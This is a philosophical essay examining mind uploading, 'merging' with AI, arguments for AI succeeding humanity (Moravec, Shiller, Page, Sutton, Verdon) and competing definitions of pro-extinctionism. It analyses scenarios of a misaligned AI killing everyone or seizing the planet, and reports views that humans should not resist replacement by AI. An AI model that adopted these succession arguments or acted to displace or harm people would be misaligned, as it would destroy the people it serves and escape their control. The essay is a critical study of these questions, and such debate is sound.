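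Torres could rightly reply that deaths belong to the process of Going Extinct. But we can't say how bad that process was until we know whether anybody died in it, and examining the machines won't settle that. Olson imagines that the Austrian Wittgenstein Society wants to bring Wittgenstein back to life from a scan of his brain. Their British colleagues fear that questioning him would be traumatic, and want only a replica. Both societies would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. Similarly, investigators could know every physical fact about Mass uploading and still disagree about whether eight billion people died or none did.

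The difference also affects how we judge people who favor uploading. One supporter of mass uploading may believe that everyone survives it, while another may believe that everyone dies and the copies will have better lives. Both accept a terminal extinction that isn't final, but the first is at worst mistaken about metaphysics, while the second wants a future that begins with everyone's death.

### If the uploads feel nothing

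Uploads might also lack consciousness. Some philosophers think that only biological systems can be conscious. Functionalists think that the right causal organization is enough, whatever the system is made of. Chalmers defends the functionalist view by asking what would happen to a person's experiences as circuits gradually replaced their neurons. The experiences might vanish suddenly, but then replacing a single neuron could end all experience. They might fade, so that the person saw a sunset in black and white while insisting that it was red. Or they might continue unchanged, which Chalmers thinks is by far the most plausible.

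Fading is easier to believe than Chalmers suggests. The circuits do exactly what the neurons did, so Dave would praise the red sunset whether or not he saw any red. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, they will stop doubting that such people are conscious. He is probably right, but they would be just as convinced if their friends felt nothing.

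If uploads aren't conscious, mass uploading leaves nobody to enjoy the future and is a normative extinction by the standard we used earlier. Chalmers says that if all that remained of him were an unconscious upload, he would arguably not exist at all. The uploads might still meet Bostrom's definition of humanity if they count as intelligent life.

The same philosophical facts presumably apply to everyone who uploads by the same procedure, so either all of them survive or all of them die. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that uploads are conscious and, if they are, a 70% chance that they are the original people. If everyone uploads, there is then a 56% chance (0.8 × 0.7) that everyone survives, and a 20% chance that no conscious person is left. By contrast, if eight billion patients had an ordinary operation with a 56% survival rate, we would expect about 4.5 billion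 of them to live.

Sam Altman's arrangement with Nectome is much less risky, because the company would preserve his brain only at his death. If doctors could later revive the brain, Chalmers thinks it would be like waking from a long coma, and Altman could then upload gradually. If technicians instead sliced and scanned it, whether he survived would be disputed, as in Mass uploading. Eight billion healthy people would have far more to lose than he would, so it would be prudent for at least some of them not to upload.

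### The "merge"

In 2016, Altman told The New Yorker that he would love to have his brain uploaded into the cloud, which he called the "full-on-crazy version" of merging with AI. His 2017 blog post *The Merge* mentions other versions, such as putting electrodes in our brains or becoming very close friends with a chatbot. Uploading raises doubts about whether you are still alive and still human, while friendship with a chatbot raises neither, so we can't judge "the merge" until we know which version someone means.

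Altman argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans would be better off merging with the machines. *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly welcomes a "fusion of man and machine" as a way for people to keep a grasp on the world. But if an upload is only a copy, the people who upload would not merge with the machines themselves, and only their replicas would.

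In the same post, Altman described an alternative to the merge, in which humans are the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one.) Elon Musk sounded more content with that role in October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for a biological bootloader (reproduced in Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

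In The Nation in July 2026, Torres quotes Altman as saying in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". A slow merge would not necessarily be Chalmers's safer procedure, which requires each brain to change slowly. A society could take fifty years to move everyone into computers while still slicing up each brain in an afternoon.

Torres argues that the merge has already begun, partly because students now hand their critical thinking over to chatbots. Torres writes that if the chatbots suddenly disappeared, these students might experience the loss as serious but reversible brain damage. But a student who can't write an essay unaided is still the same person and a member of *Homo sapiens*, though such dependence would be a good reason to change how we teach.

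The essay's description of life after uploading is more worrying, because Torres expects uploads to share memories and personality traits at the click of a button until everyone merges into one digital hive mind. *Homo sapiens* would already be gone by then, so the hive mind mainly threatens persons. A woman who survived the scan might not survive having a million strangers' memories mixed with hers. Chalmers thinks we could survive even a complete redesign of our minds if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before, but according to an essay in Nautilus, people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it.

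Torres also thinks that uploading won't be offered to everyone, because the billionaires want to escape from the rest of us. The digital afterlife, Torres writes, "is not for the 99.9 percent". The remaining 0.1% would be about eight million people. If they uploaded and everyone else died out, that too would be a terminal extinction but not a final one, although nearly all of humanity would be dead on any theory of personal identity. Torres predicts that the elites will merge with AI to survive. But if Torres's argument about copies is sound, the elites will die too, and their uploads will be copies that believe they survived.

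## Succession by AI: heirs, replacements and killers

An AI system built from scratch is not a copy of anyone, so nobody could hope to wake up as one. Its makers might still hope that it would be humanity's heir. The roboticist Hans Moravec expressed this hope in *Mind Children* (1988). The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* opens with the passage in which he foresaw a world where the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

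### Moravec's children of the mind

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) says humans have two kinds of heredity. We pass on our genes through DNA and our culture through example, language, books and machines. He argues that the cultural part already contains far more information than the biological part and changes much faster. So far culture has needed human brains to carry it. Once robots can do everything we do, it can continue without us, and libraries can store our genes.

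Moravec expected this to happen in stages. Between 2000 and 2010, robots would have about the brain power of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". Over the next three decades, they would learn like small mammals, then plan by simulating their surroundings, as monkeys perhaps do, and finally reason like people. After 2050, machines could run the companies and do the research. Moravec calls them the children of our minds because they would learn our skills and share our goals.

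Moravec leaves open whether this would be replacement or transformation. He writes that, depending on your point of view, humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or will have shed some of its inherited limits and become something new. Both descriptions fit if a lineage can run through culture as well as genes. But a student who learns everything her teacher knows is not a later stage of her teacher. Similarly, if robots inherited our culture, something of ours would survive, but it would not follow that humanity had survived.

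His predictions about the remaining humans also vary. In the 1991 essay, the machines expand into space and leave the Earth to us as a nature preserve, which is a version of Coexistence. In a 1995 interview with Wired, he expected the machines to eventually want the planet for their own purposes. He doubted that humanity would last long after that and thought the takeover would be "swift and painless", according to a record in Elon University's database of predictions. Yet Elon University also quotes him as saying in the same interview that robots "won't mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children" means the extinction of their parents' generation.

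Moravec's comparison of AIs to children fits a succession by heirs, in which people live out their lives among the machines that will follow them. Children normally outlive their parents without killing them, so the comparison doesn't fit a takeover that kills people early, even painlessly.

Moravec also said that he only wanted to give people a choice. They could buy a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious, and then one that lovingly explains why they shouldn't do what they want. Each purchase might be voluntary and sensible, but people who buy household robots have not agreed to let robots inherit the planet.

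### What an heir would have to be

A machine that kills everyone is a successor in the loose sense we used for Torres's six kinds of extinction, but the word "heir" suggests more than coming afterwards. A burglar who kills a homeowner and moves into her house is not her heir, and many legal systems would stop him from inheriting even if he were her son. In the table, we test two of our cases against some possible conditions for being an heir.

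| Possible condition | AI heirs | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans made it | Yes | Yes |
| It carries on our culture | Yes | Our knowledge at most |
| It shares our values | Largely | No |
| It has moral status | Yes | Probably not |
| It is conscious | Yes | No |
| Humans agreed to the handover | Yes | No |

Being made by humans is clearly not enough to make a machine our successor, since we make both machines. But *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) suggests that a superintelligence that destroyed us might be a "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it and it would contain much of what we have been and done. The paper compares it to Cain, who killed his brother and then had both good and bad descendants.

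Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, thinks we have little reason to expect such a machine to have the qualities we would want in a successor. In the usual scenarios, engineers design it purely as a tool, and it pursues its goal perversely, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster.

Erler's point shows why inheriting knowledge differs from inheriting values. A con man may understand his victim's hopes better than her friends do. An AI that has read every novel may know what grief is like for us and not care. Elon Musk compared AI to a very smart child when he testified in 2026 at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said you can't control the child once it has grown up, but you can try to instil values such as honesty and caring about humanity, according to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*.

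AI heirs need not agree with us about everything. We inherited much of Aristotle's thought but rejected his defense of slavery. If AI heirs concluded that one of our practices was cruel, they might be continuing our morality much as we have continued his. They would stop being our moral heirs only if they no longer cared about the kinds of reasons that led us to reject slavery.

Consciousness is not enough to make a machine our heir either. Suppose a machine feels a faint, constant contentment and has no thoughts. It would have some moral status, as a mouse does, but if we left the planet to a billion such machines, very little of human life would continue. Most people would still want an heir to be conscious, because an heir without consciousness could not enjoy what it inherited.

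Consent concerns how the handover happens, since the same machines, with the same science and friendships, could receive the world as a gift or seize it by poisoning us. Machines that poisoned us would have no right to what they took. But their descendants a thousand years later would have killed nobody, and it would be odd to use their ancestors' crime as a reason to deny that they carried on human culture. So a succession that is unjust for lack of consent could still leave something worth having, depending on the machines' minds and values.

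It is also unclear whose consent would be enough. In the AI heirs scenario, each couple decides whether to have children, so nobody needs to speak for humanity. But humans would die out this way only if almost everyone chose not to have children. If one community kept having them, anyone who wanted to complete the handover would have to wait or use force.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we ought to bring about something like AI heirs. His argument goes roughly like this:

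1. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
2. We will be able to make artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours.
3. Resources are limited and would do more good if they supported artificial creatures instead of humans.
4. Humans could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to us would be low.
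5. So once we can make such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the resources.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He leaves open whether we would have a duty to do this, claiming only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He allows that people may still have a right to biological children.

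Shiller defends the first premise by comparing it with a principle about harm. Most of us think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves a little by wrecking the climate for later generations. But a different climate policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer would otherwise never have existed. If their lives are worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. Shiller infers that we must have a reason to avoid a future with less well-being, which explains why we should hold back, and that we then have a similar reason to choose a future with more.

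He adds that nearly every large policy will cause some harm in the distant future, so if benefits to future people counted for nothing, we could hardly do anything. But a critic could count benefits only as compensation for harms. The water a village well provides may make up for the occasional accident, but it doesn't follow that we should create more villagers to drink it.

The climate example also makes the premise look more plausible than it is. Whoever is alive in 2200 will need a tolerable climate, but a robot that is never made isn't deprived of anything. And people who believe in conserving valuable things that already exist don't think we must replace a good thing whenever a better one becomes available. Shiller considers our attachment to our species understandable but compares it to biases in favor of our own sex or race.

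The second premise assumes that we can make artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it would be comparatively easy to leave out human vices such as callousness and cruelty. The second assumption requires engineers to give a machine the character they intend, which the makers of Misaligned AI tried and failed to do.

Shiller also considers the objection that perfect lives would be shallow because struggle gives our lives depth. He replies that we could give our creations whatever struggles were good for them. If searching for love and usually failing makes life richer, we could make creatures that do the same. It is very unlikely that evolution has already given us exactly the right amount of misery. This is a good reply, though it requires the designers to know how much misery is right.

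Shiller expects it to be easier to replace humans with artificial creatures designed from scratch than to improve them, because human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. He adds that even perfect humans would need a great deal of food and space, while artificial creatures might need no organic material.

The third premise is the weakest. Moravec's machines move into space, where resources are far greater, and leave the Earth to us. If artificial creatures can live on sunlight and asteroids, they have little need for our farmland. Shiller himself says we could keep a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity. By the highest estimate given earlier, 40,000 people would be enough to keep the species going. Going from 40,000 people to none would free about 0.0005% of the resources that eight billion people use. Anyone who gives the survival of *Homo sapiens*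 even slight value should therefore stop at 40,000. At most, Shiller's argument supports a very small human population, not extinction.

In a footnote he says he finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and replace the desperate lives of wild animals with artificial lives of optimal well-being. Readers who find this appalling may want to reconsider accepting the first premise.

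The fourth premise depends on how the last humans feel. Shiller thinks they need not despair, because they would have each other and their artificial descendants. Scheffler predicted that people would lose their attachments if nothing came after them, so people with heirs might keep theirs. A composer might be glad that conscious machines would still play her music. But a man who has always wanted grandchildren would not consider his loss small, and he might not find robots a consolation.

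Shiller says that we can also read the argument as a *reductio*, in which the unacceptable conclusion shows that at least one assumption is false. A skeptic could deny that we will ever make artificial minds or know that we have made them, insist that something about humans is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe future generations little. Shiller calls doubts about artificial minds very reasonable but warns that they do not answer the moral question. Someone who relies on these doubts has no answer ready if scientists one day dispel them.

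### Page, Sutton and the next step in evolution

Larry Page, the Google co-founder, is probably the most famous supporter of succession by AI, but his view is known mainly through other people. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an exchange between Page and Musk and calls Page's position "digital utopianism", a label that SuperSummary's *Life 3.0* repeats. The words that writers usually attribute to Page are Tegmark's summary, which Torres quotes in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. It includes the remark about the next step in cosmic evolution, quoted earlier, and a prediction that if we let digital minds be free, the outcome is "almost certain to be good".

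Musk gave a harsher version in his testimony in April 2026. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Musk also said Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI, according to *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* by Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026), who had asked Google for comment.

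Someone could easily agree with Tegmark's version and be horrified by Musk's. Tegmark's Page expects freedom for digital minds to turn out well, whereas in Musk's version Page accepts the death of every human as long as AI survives, even if the AI has a bad life or no experiences at all. Musk runs a company that competes with Google, and Tegmark is his friend, so neither is a neutral witness.

The word "speciesist" fits a person who thinks a conscious machine's suffering doesn't matter because the machine is made of silicon, but not a person who objects to the killing of eight billion people. Conscious machines could object on the same grounds if we planned to switch them all off.

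Truthdig quotes Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (a method by which AI systems learn from rewards), as saying that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence", and that we should not resist. The advice not to resist doesn't follow from the prediction. Death is inevitable too, but we still take antibiotics to delay it. Even if AI will succeed us, we may be able to influence whether this happens in twenty years or twenty thousand, whether anyone dies by violence, and what the successors are like.

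Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, predicts that humans "will not remain the crown of creation". He accepts this because he sees humanity as a tiny part of a grander process that leads the universe towards greater complexity. But complexity doesn't make something valuable. A misaligned AI might build factories more complex than a rainforest, with nobody there to find them beautiful.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon leads effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Verdon said that the consciousness e/acc hopes to preserve doesn't have to be human, and that he was working on moving it into inorganic matter. He argues that humans are poorly adapted to space and that some other form of life will settle it. Other supporters sound friendlier to humans. The investor Garry Tan, for example, wrote that e/acc doesn't want to replace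 humans with robots and that more technology means more humans.

Torres suspects that such reassurances are marketing. They may be, but Verdon's answer doesn't prove it. A person who values consciousness in any kind of body can also want plenty of humans around without contradiction. Someone would have to ask Verdon directly to learn whether he would accept our disappearance.

Enthusiasm for the end of biological reproduction also turns up in private. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a recent dinner party in Silicon Valley where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were lucky to be in the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could now upload themselves instead. The remark is one guest's later paraphrase, so it is slim evidence of how common the attitude is.

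These people may claim that AI will succeed us, that this would be preferable or permissible, or that others should do something about it.

| Person | Prediction | Preference or permission | Call to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Robots could take over all essential work by about 2050 | Welcomes it | Help the process along (1989); give people a choice (1995) |
| Shiller | We may well be able to create better artificial lives | Prefers those lives to ours | Replace ourselves without force, once we can |
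| Page, according to Tegmark | Free digital minds will almost certainly bring a good outcome | Prefers digital life as the next step | Let digital minds be free |
| Page, according to Musk | None | Permits human extinction if AI survives | None |
| Sutton | Succession is inevitable | Permits it | Do not resist |
| Schmidhuber | Humans will lose their top position | Permits it | None |
| Verdon | Another form of life will settle space | Consciousness need not be human | Build advanced AI quickly |
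| Lavazza and Vilaça | None | Prefer that humans survive | Prepare successors as a fallback |

Moravec's 1989 entry comes from an article, quoted in Truthdig, in which he describes himself as cheerfully concluding that the human race is in its last century and suggesting how to help the process along. The "None" entries are based only on the statements discussed here. Page, for example, might well have predictions that Musk didn't mention in court.

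### Artificial descendants as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça don't want AI to take our place if we can avoid it. They think that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and they share the philosopher Guy Kahane's worry that, if there is no life elsewhere, the end of life on Earth might be the end of value in the universe. But if we were going to die out anyway, for example from irreversible climate change or incurable viruses, they argue that we should try to save part of that value.

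Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot, Klara, will learn to impersonate her seriously ill daughter. Similarly, AI-driven robots could observe real people and absorb their memories, tastes and habits. The robots would then continue a society like ours, with as few of its present flaws as possible.

Since we probably couldn't build billions of such robots, someone would have to choose whom to copy. We might prefer novelists, because they can express a wide range of feelings, or the elderly, because they have had more experiences. We might exclude criminals. A society of only kind and submissive Klaras might not work well, since people sometimes need to be tough with one another. Lavazza and Vilaça would leave such choices to a machine-learning algorithm, which they hope would be less biased than human experts. People could vote in advance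 to rely on it.

However, someone still has to choose the algorithm's goals. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest training it on general characteristics such as non-violence and prosocial attitudes. But a monk and a general might disagree about how much non-violence a society needs, and an algorithm trained to favor non-violence can't settle their dispute impartially.

The robots would probably lack consciousness, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would preserve some of what we value. They might make sacrifices for one another, as Klara does when she gives up one of her components for Josie, and this could give them their own kind of moral status. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up evolution until beings like us appeared again.

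Erler questions how much an unconscious existence would be worth. He thinks few of us would want to live longer if we had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, aware of nothing, even if we became brilliant pianists. He similarly doubts the value of a world of skilled machines with no conscious observer. This objection doesn't rule out the proposal to restart life, since a robot doesn't need feelings to look after an incubator. But the robot would then be a caretaker, valuable mainly for the conscious beings it might bring back. If those beings were members of *Homo sapiens*, our extinction would not have been terminal.

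Erler also worries that this effort would be better spent on preventing our extinction. He grants that it might be irresponsible to have no backup plan, but the plan works better against some threats than others. A slow catastrophe would give people time to build the robots, but a nuclear war would not, so some robots would have to be ready beforehand. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might even stop a rogue AI, but Erler answers that machines capable of stopping it could presumably save us too.

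If conscious successors also preserved the people they copied, Erler would call our extinction "benign", because the individuals would survive even though humanity would disappear. If AI heirs succeed us, the humans die of old age and the machines are new individuals, so the term doesn't cover that case, even if the machines are happy and the humans made way for them willingly.

### Three complaints against the killer

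Shiller would condemn Misaligned AI because the machine's existence contains no well-being and its victims don't die out gradually or in comfort. People who care mainly about living humans, or about *Homo sapiens*, condemn it too, and we can separate their objections by changing the case.

First, suppose that the machine is conscious and spends millions of years enjoying mathematics and the company of its copies. People who want only a worthy successor then have little left to object to, and some might prefer this outcome to Asteroid. But the machine has still killed eight billion people, who had plans and children to raise, so those who care about living people have no less reason to object than if it felt nothing.

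Next, suppose that an unconscious machine harms nobody and takes over the planet only after people have freely stopped having children and the last person has died. Someone who cares only about people who are already alive may have no objection. Someone who hoped for a worthy successor finds the result as empty as the one in Childless, and someone who wanted *Homo sapiens* to continue has lost what they cared about.

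Finally, suppose the AI kills almost everyone but lets 40,000 people live comfortably in one valley. The species survives, so someone who cares only about that might call this a narrow escape. Anyone who cares about the victims will call it one of the worst crimes imaginable. Finneron-Burns notes that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual humans, and this case is an extreme example.

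These complaints lead to different precautions. A person who wants worthy successors has reason to study machine consciousness before anyone builds a superintelligence. Someone concerned with living people may care more about whether its makers can control it. A person who wants *Homo sapiens* to continue might worry even about a safe, conscious and likeable AI, since people might willingly make way for it.

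### Could we tell whether the heirs are conscious?

We stipulated that the machines in the AI heirs scenario are conscious, but there is no agreed way to find out whether real machines are.

Computationalism, a close relative of the functionalism that Chalmers defends, implies that a copy of a conscious brain's internal computational organization would also be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça, drawing on the philosopher Susan Schneider, object that this relies on strong assumptions and that we seem a long way from building such a copy. Even if computationalism is true, it clearly implies consciousness only for machines organized like a conscious brain, and an AI that learned to talk by predicting text may be organized very differently.

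In 2017, Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a test for whether a machine has experiences of its own. An interviewer asks the machine whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical body, or what it makes of reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and swapping bodies. The interviewer might also look for behavior such as commemorating the dead. If the machine had never encountered these ideas but grasped them at once, that would give us some reason to think it has such experiences.

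Lavazza and Vilaça think that advanced language models could easily pass the test for consciousness unless their makers restricted their training data. Such a model may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of out-of-body experiences, and could produce another without having had any experience. But if its makers removed every such description from the training data, a conscious machine might fail merely because it lacked the words.

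With other people and animals, we rely on more than behavior, because they also resemble us on the inside. Shiller extends this reasoning to machines that behave as we do because of similar cognitive processes. The similarity of the processes matters because the same behavior can be learned in different ways. A language model, for example, learns to talk about pain by reading what people have written about it, whereas a child learns to after grazing her knee.

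Moravec was more confident. In a passage from *Mind Children* collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he saw the beginnings of awareness in the internal models that let machines represent the world, and he believed this awareness would evolve into consciousness comparable with ours. That evolution may happen, but a car's navigation system also contains a model of the roads around it, and few drivers think it is aware of them.

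This uncertainty makes broad definitions of humanity hard to apply. Greaves and MacAskill's definition covers descendants of at least comparable moral status. If moral status requires consciousness, we can't say whether a world with ten billion AI systems contains ten billion humans or none. Requiring only intelligence, as Bostrom does, avoids this problem but may count an AI that killed all Homo sapiens as part of humanity.

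We could wrongly believe that machines are conscious and let ourselves die out for their sake, or wrongly believe that they feel nothing and work billions of them to exhaustion. Both mistakes would be terrible, but people could still discover the second and stop, whereas nobody would be left to correct the first. So even someone willing to make way for conscious machines has a strong reason not to do so on a guess that they are conscious.

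Asking AIs whether humanity would live on in them wouldn't help, because an unconscious AI trained on our books might also say yes.

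## When is a view pro-extinctionist?

Someone might be willing to let conscious machines replace humanity, but only after proof that the machines are conscious. Until then, she would defend *Homo sapiens* against every threat. Torres might still call her a pro-extinctionist, but whether she is one depends on how the term is defined.

### Three definitions

Torres defined pro-extinctionism in at least three ways in 2025.

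- *Better*: In a paper on superintelligence, Torres writes that the most influential versions claim only that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.
- *Should*: In an article for health professionals, Torres defines it as the view that our species should go extinct.
- *Aim*: In Truthdig, Torres describes pro-extinctionists as aiming to bring about terminal extinction. Some want final extinction too, while others want successors to take our place.

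Whether a person counts as a pro-extinctionist can depend on the definition. Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century pessimist, thought it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. Mantella (2026) counts him as a pro-extinctionist, but Torres notes that he never explicitly joined them. Both can be right, because Schopenhauer seems to have thought our absence would be better without saying we should bring it about.

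Someone can also think that humanity should go extinct without thinking that the world would be better for it. A woman might believe that creating a child always wrongs the child, because nobody can ask its permission. She would conclude that everyone should stop having children and accept that our species should therefore go extinct. She might still regret the loss of humanity and think a world without people worse than this one.

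To *aim* at human extinction requires more than an opinion, since most people who think we should die out do very little about it. A company could also aim to replace us purely for profit, without thinking that our absence would be better or that we should die out.

Calling a world without humanity "better" doesn't imply that it would be good. The philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks that an empty world is the best possible world, but he wouldn't call it good. Torres's survey of philosophers asked whether a world without humanity would be good, but a commenter on Daily Nous expected many people to answer a different question, whether it would be better than a world with us in it.

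Torres gives a fourth definition in a call for papers, where Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism is the view that advanced AI or some other posthuman "ought to replace our species in the coming decades". This excludes people who want no successors and those who would be content to wait a thousand years for them.

### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres separates *Going Extinct*, the process of dying out, from *Being Extinct*, the state that follows. Dying and being dead differ in the same way, so a patient may dread the pain of dying but not mind the thought of no longer existing, or may dread both.

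Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them early. Torres calls this the consensus view. People disagree about whether Being Extinct makes extinction any better or worse.

- *Equivalence views*: Extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in Going Extinct.
- *Further-loss views*: Being Extinct is bad too, because of what the world would then lack.
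- *Pro-extinctionist views*: Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

If a plague killed more and more people over a week, people who hold any of these views, apart from a few fanatics, would think things were getting worse as the toll rose from 1% to 99% of humanity. When the last person died, an equivalence theorist would think the badness had levelled off, while a further-loss theorist would think it had jumped. A pro-extinctionist would think the situation had improved, however dreadful the plague was.

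Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of us and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. When the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people about a similar comparison in 2019, most disagreed with Parfit. Carl Sagan's arithmetic helps explain Parfit's answer. If about five billion people are alive at any time, each lives for a century, and our species lasts another ten million years, 500 trillion people are still to come. Other further-loss theorists care more about science, art or friendship. The philosopher Günther Anders thought that if humanity went extinct, the dead would die a "second death", because nobody would remember them.

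Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, a published reply to Torres, objects that Torres never makes clear why these three views are the main ones. But there is a simple reason for this division, since Being Extinct must be worse than continuing to exist, better, or neither. Vilaça is more convincing in objecting that Torres cites very few texts when reporting what whole groups of people believe.

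Whether a person's view is pro-extinctionist may depend on the type of extinction. Moravec dreaded an end without successors, and so held a further-loss view of final extinction. But he welcomed the prospect of machines replacing us, which made him pro-extinctionist about terminal extinction with worthy successors.

### The people who want nothing to follow us

Efilists, whose name comes from "life" spelled backward, want final extinction. They combine antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, with pro-mortalism, which holds that suicide and, on some versions, murder can be justified because they spare people further suffering. Their position rests on negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only duty is to minimize suffering. Efilists would press a button that erased the world, because nothing would be left to suffer.

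In May 2025 an efilist named Guy Edward Bartkus set off a bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four other people. Torres estimates in Truthdig that the movement has perhaps a few hundred members.

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", also wants us to leave no successors, but it rejects any method that would cause suffering or shorten lives. David Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only a dying-extinction. In a draft paper, Knutsson suspects that dramatic acts have received more attention than plain ones, and he explicitly sets aside bombing the planet in the hope of ending humanity.

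All three of Torres's 2025 definitions cover both the efilists and the voluntary movement, so none of them distinguishes a man who bombs a clinic from a couple who decide not to have children and hand out leaflets. The difference matters when Torres writes that people in Silicon Valley are "no less set on eliminating our species" than the efilists. Efilism horrifies us mostly because of what its followers would do to living people, and someone can share their hope for a world without *Homo sapiens* without being willing to hurt anybody.

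Torres would reply that the voluntary movement at least insists on consent, whereas a belief that AI must succeed us is compatible with a violent takeover. People who hold that belief also have far more money and power than any efilist. These are good reasons to worry about these people, but both concern Going Extinct.

### The charge in four premises

Torres's case against transhumanists and longtermists goes roughly like this:

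1. Most people take "human extinction" to mean the end of *Homo sapiens*, so writers who define "human" more broadly mislead them.
2. The accused welcome a posthuman future, and they either want *Homo sapiens* to disappear from it or don't mind if it does.
3. *Homo sapiens* would not last long in such a future.
4. So even the people who merely don't mind are pro-extinctionists in practice.

Torres uses the term *extinction neutralism* for indifference to whether *Homo sapiens* survives once posthumans exist. Torres places nearly everyone in the TESCREAL movements somewhere between neutralism and outright pro-extinctionism.

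### What people hear in the word "extinction"

In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of others signed it. The statement doesn't specify whose extinction.

A reader would probably picture everyone dying, especially since the same sentence mentions pandemics and nuclear war. A signatory who defined humanity broadly could have pictured the loss of our successors too. This difference hardly affects what the signatories were asking for. People with either definition have reason to prevent an unfeeling AI from killing everyone, because that would end *Homo sapiens* and leave no worthy successor. But the ambiguity would do harm if somebody used the statement to raise money for building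 worthy successors.

In an essay on digital eugenics, Torres accuses opponents of relying on "two linguistic tricks". They use "humanity" to include posthumans, and they say "extinction" when they mean only final extinction. The first trick would be enough, because if humanity includes all our successors, its extinction already means that no successors are left.

Torres offers little evidence of what the public means by "human extinction". A 2017 survey cited in Truthdig found that about 40% of Americans thought global warming had at least a 50% chance of causing human extinction. In another, from 2023, 55% were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten "the existence of the human race". These surveys measured fear of extinction, but a researcher could test what people mean by it by describing Gradual enhancement and AI heirs and asking whether humans had gone extinct in each.

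The answers might not favor Torres as clearly as they expect. In the discussion on Daily Nous, one philosopher said that on the Christian view, humans will live forever. Torres agreed that on the standard Christian account, people with new and glorified bodies would still be human. Many ordinary people may therefore already believe that humans can change drastically and remain human. (They may also think that God can do this and a technology company can't.)

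The accused can also point out that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill all state their definitions in print, so it is hard to call this sneaky. But somebody who hears a longtermist say on the radio that we must prevent human extinction may not know those definitions. A speaker can mislead an audience without meaning to, but can easily avoid this by adding, "I mean the end of our species and of anything worthwhile that might follow it."

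So the premise is probably true of casual speech about asteroids and plagues, where nobody has to choose between the definitions. That is a reason to ask for clearer language, but we can't infer from it what people accused of pro-extinctionism want.

### Do the accused want us gone?

Some people come close to saying so. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco on the "Worthy Successor". He uses the phrase for a posthuman intelligence so capable and valuable that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, control the government and the future of life. According to Torres, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told an interviewer that he meets many people in AI who believe it would be good to wipe out people. Lanier's remark is secondhand and includes no figure for how many people he means. Faggella's definition concerns who is in control, and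 people could lose control of their governments without going extinct.

Other quotations are harder to classify. Torres includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist community, because he said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable way, to create superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off." But Brennan reports that Yudkowsky also wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to wipe us out. He may be willing to make this terrible trade but think that nobody can currently meet its conditions.

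When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated, said the question contained many others, and then answered yes. The hesitation alarmed Torres. But someone who wants our bodies to change completely has good reason to ask what Douthat meant by "the human race".

We can make the question more precise by comparing three futures: one with only humans, one with only posthumans, and one with both. Shiller ranks posthumans alone above both together, because humans would use resources that posthumans could use better. Another person may rank both together first, posthumans alone second, and humans alone last. She would choose posthumans over humans if only one could exist, but she would still regard human extinction as a loss.

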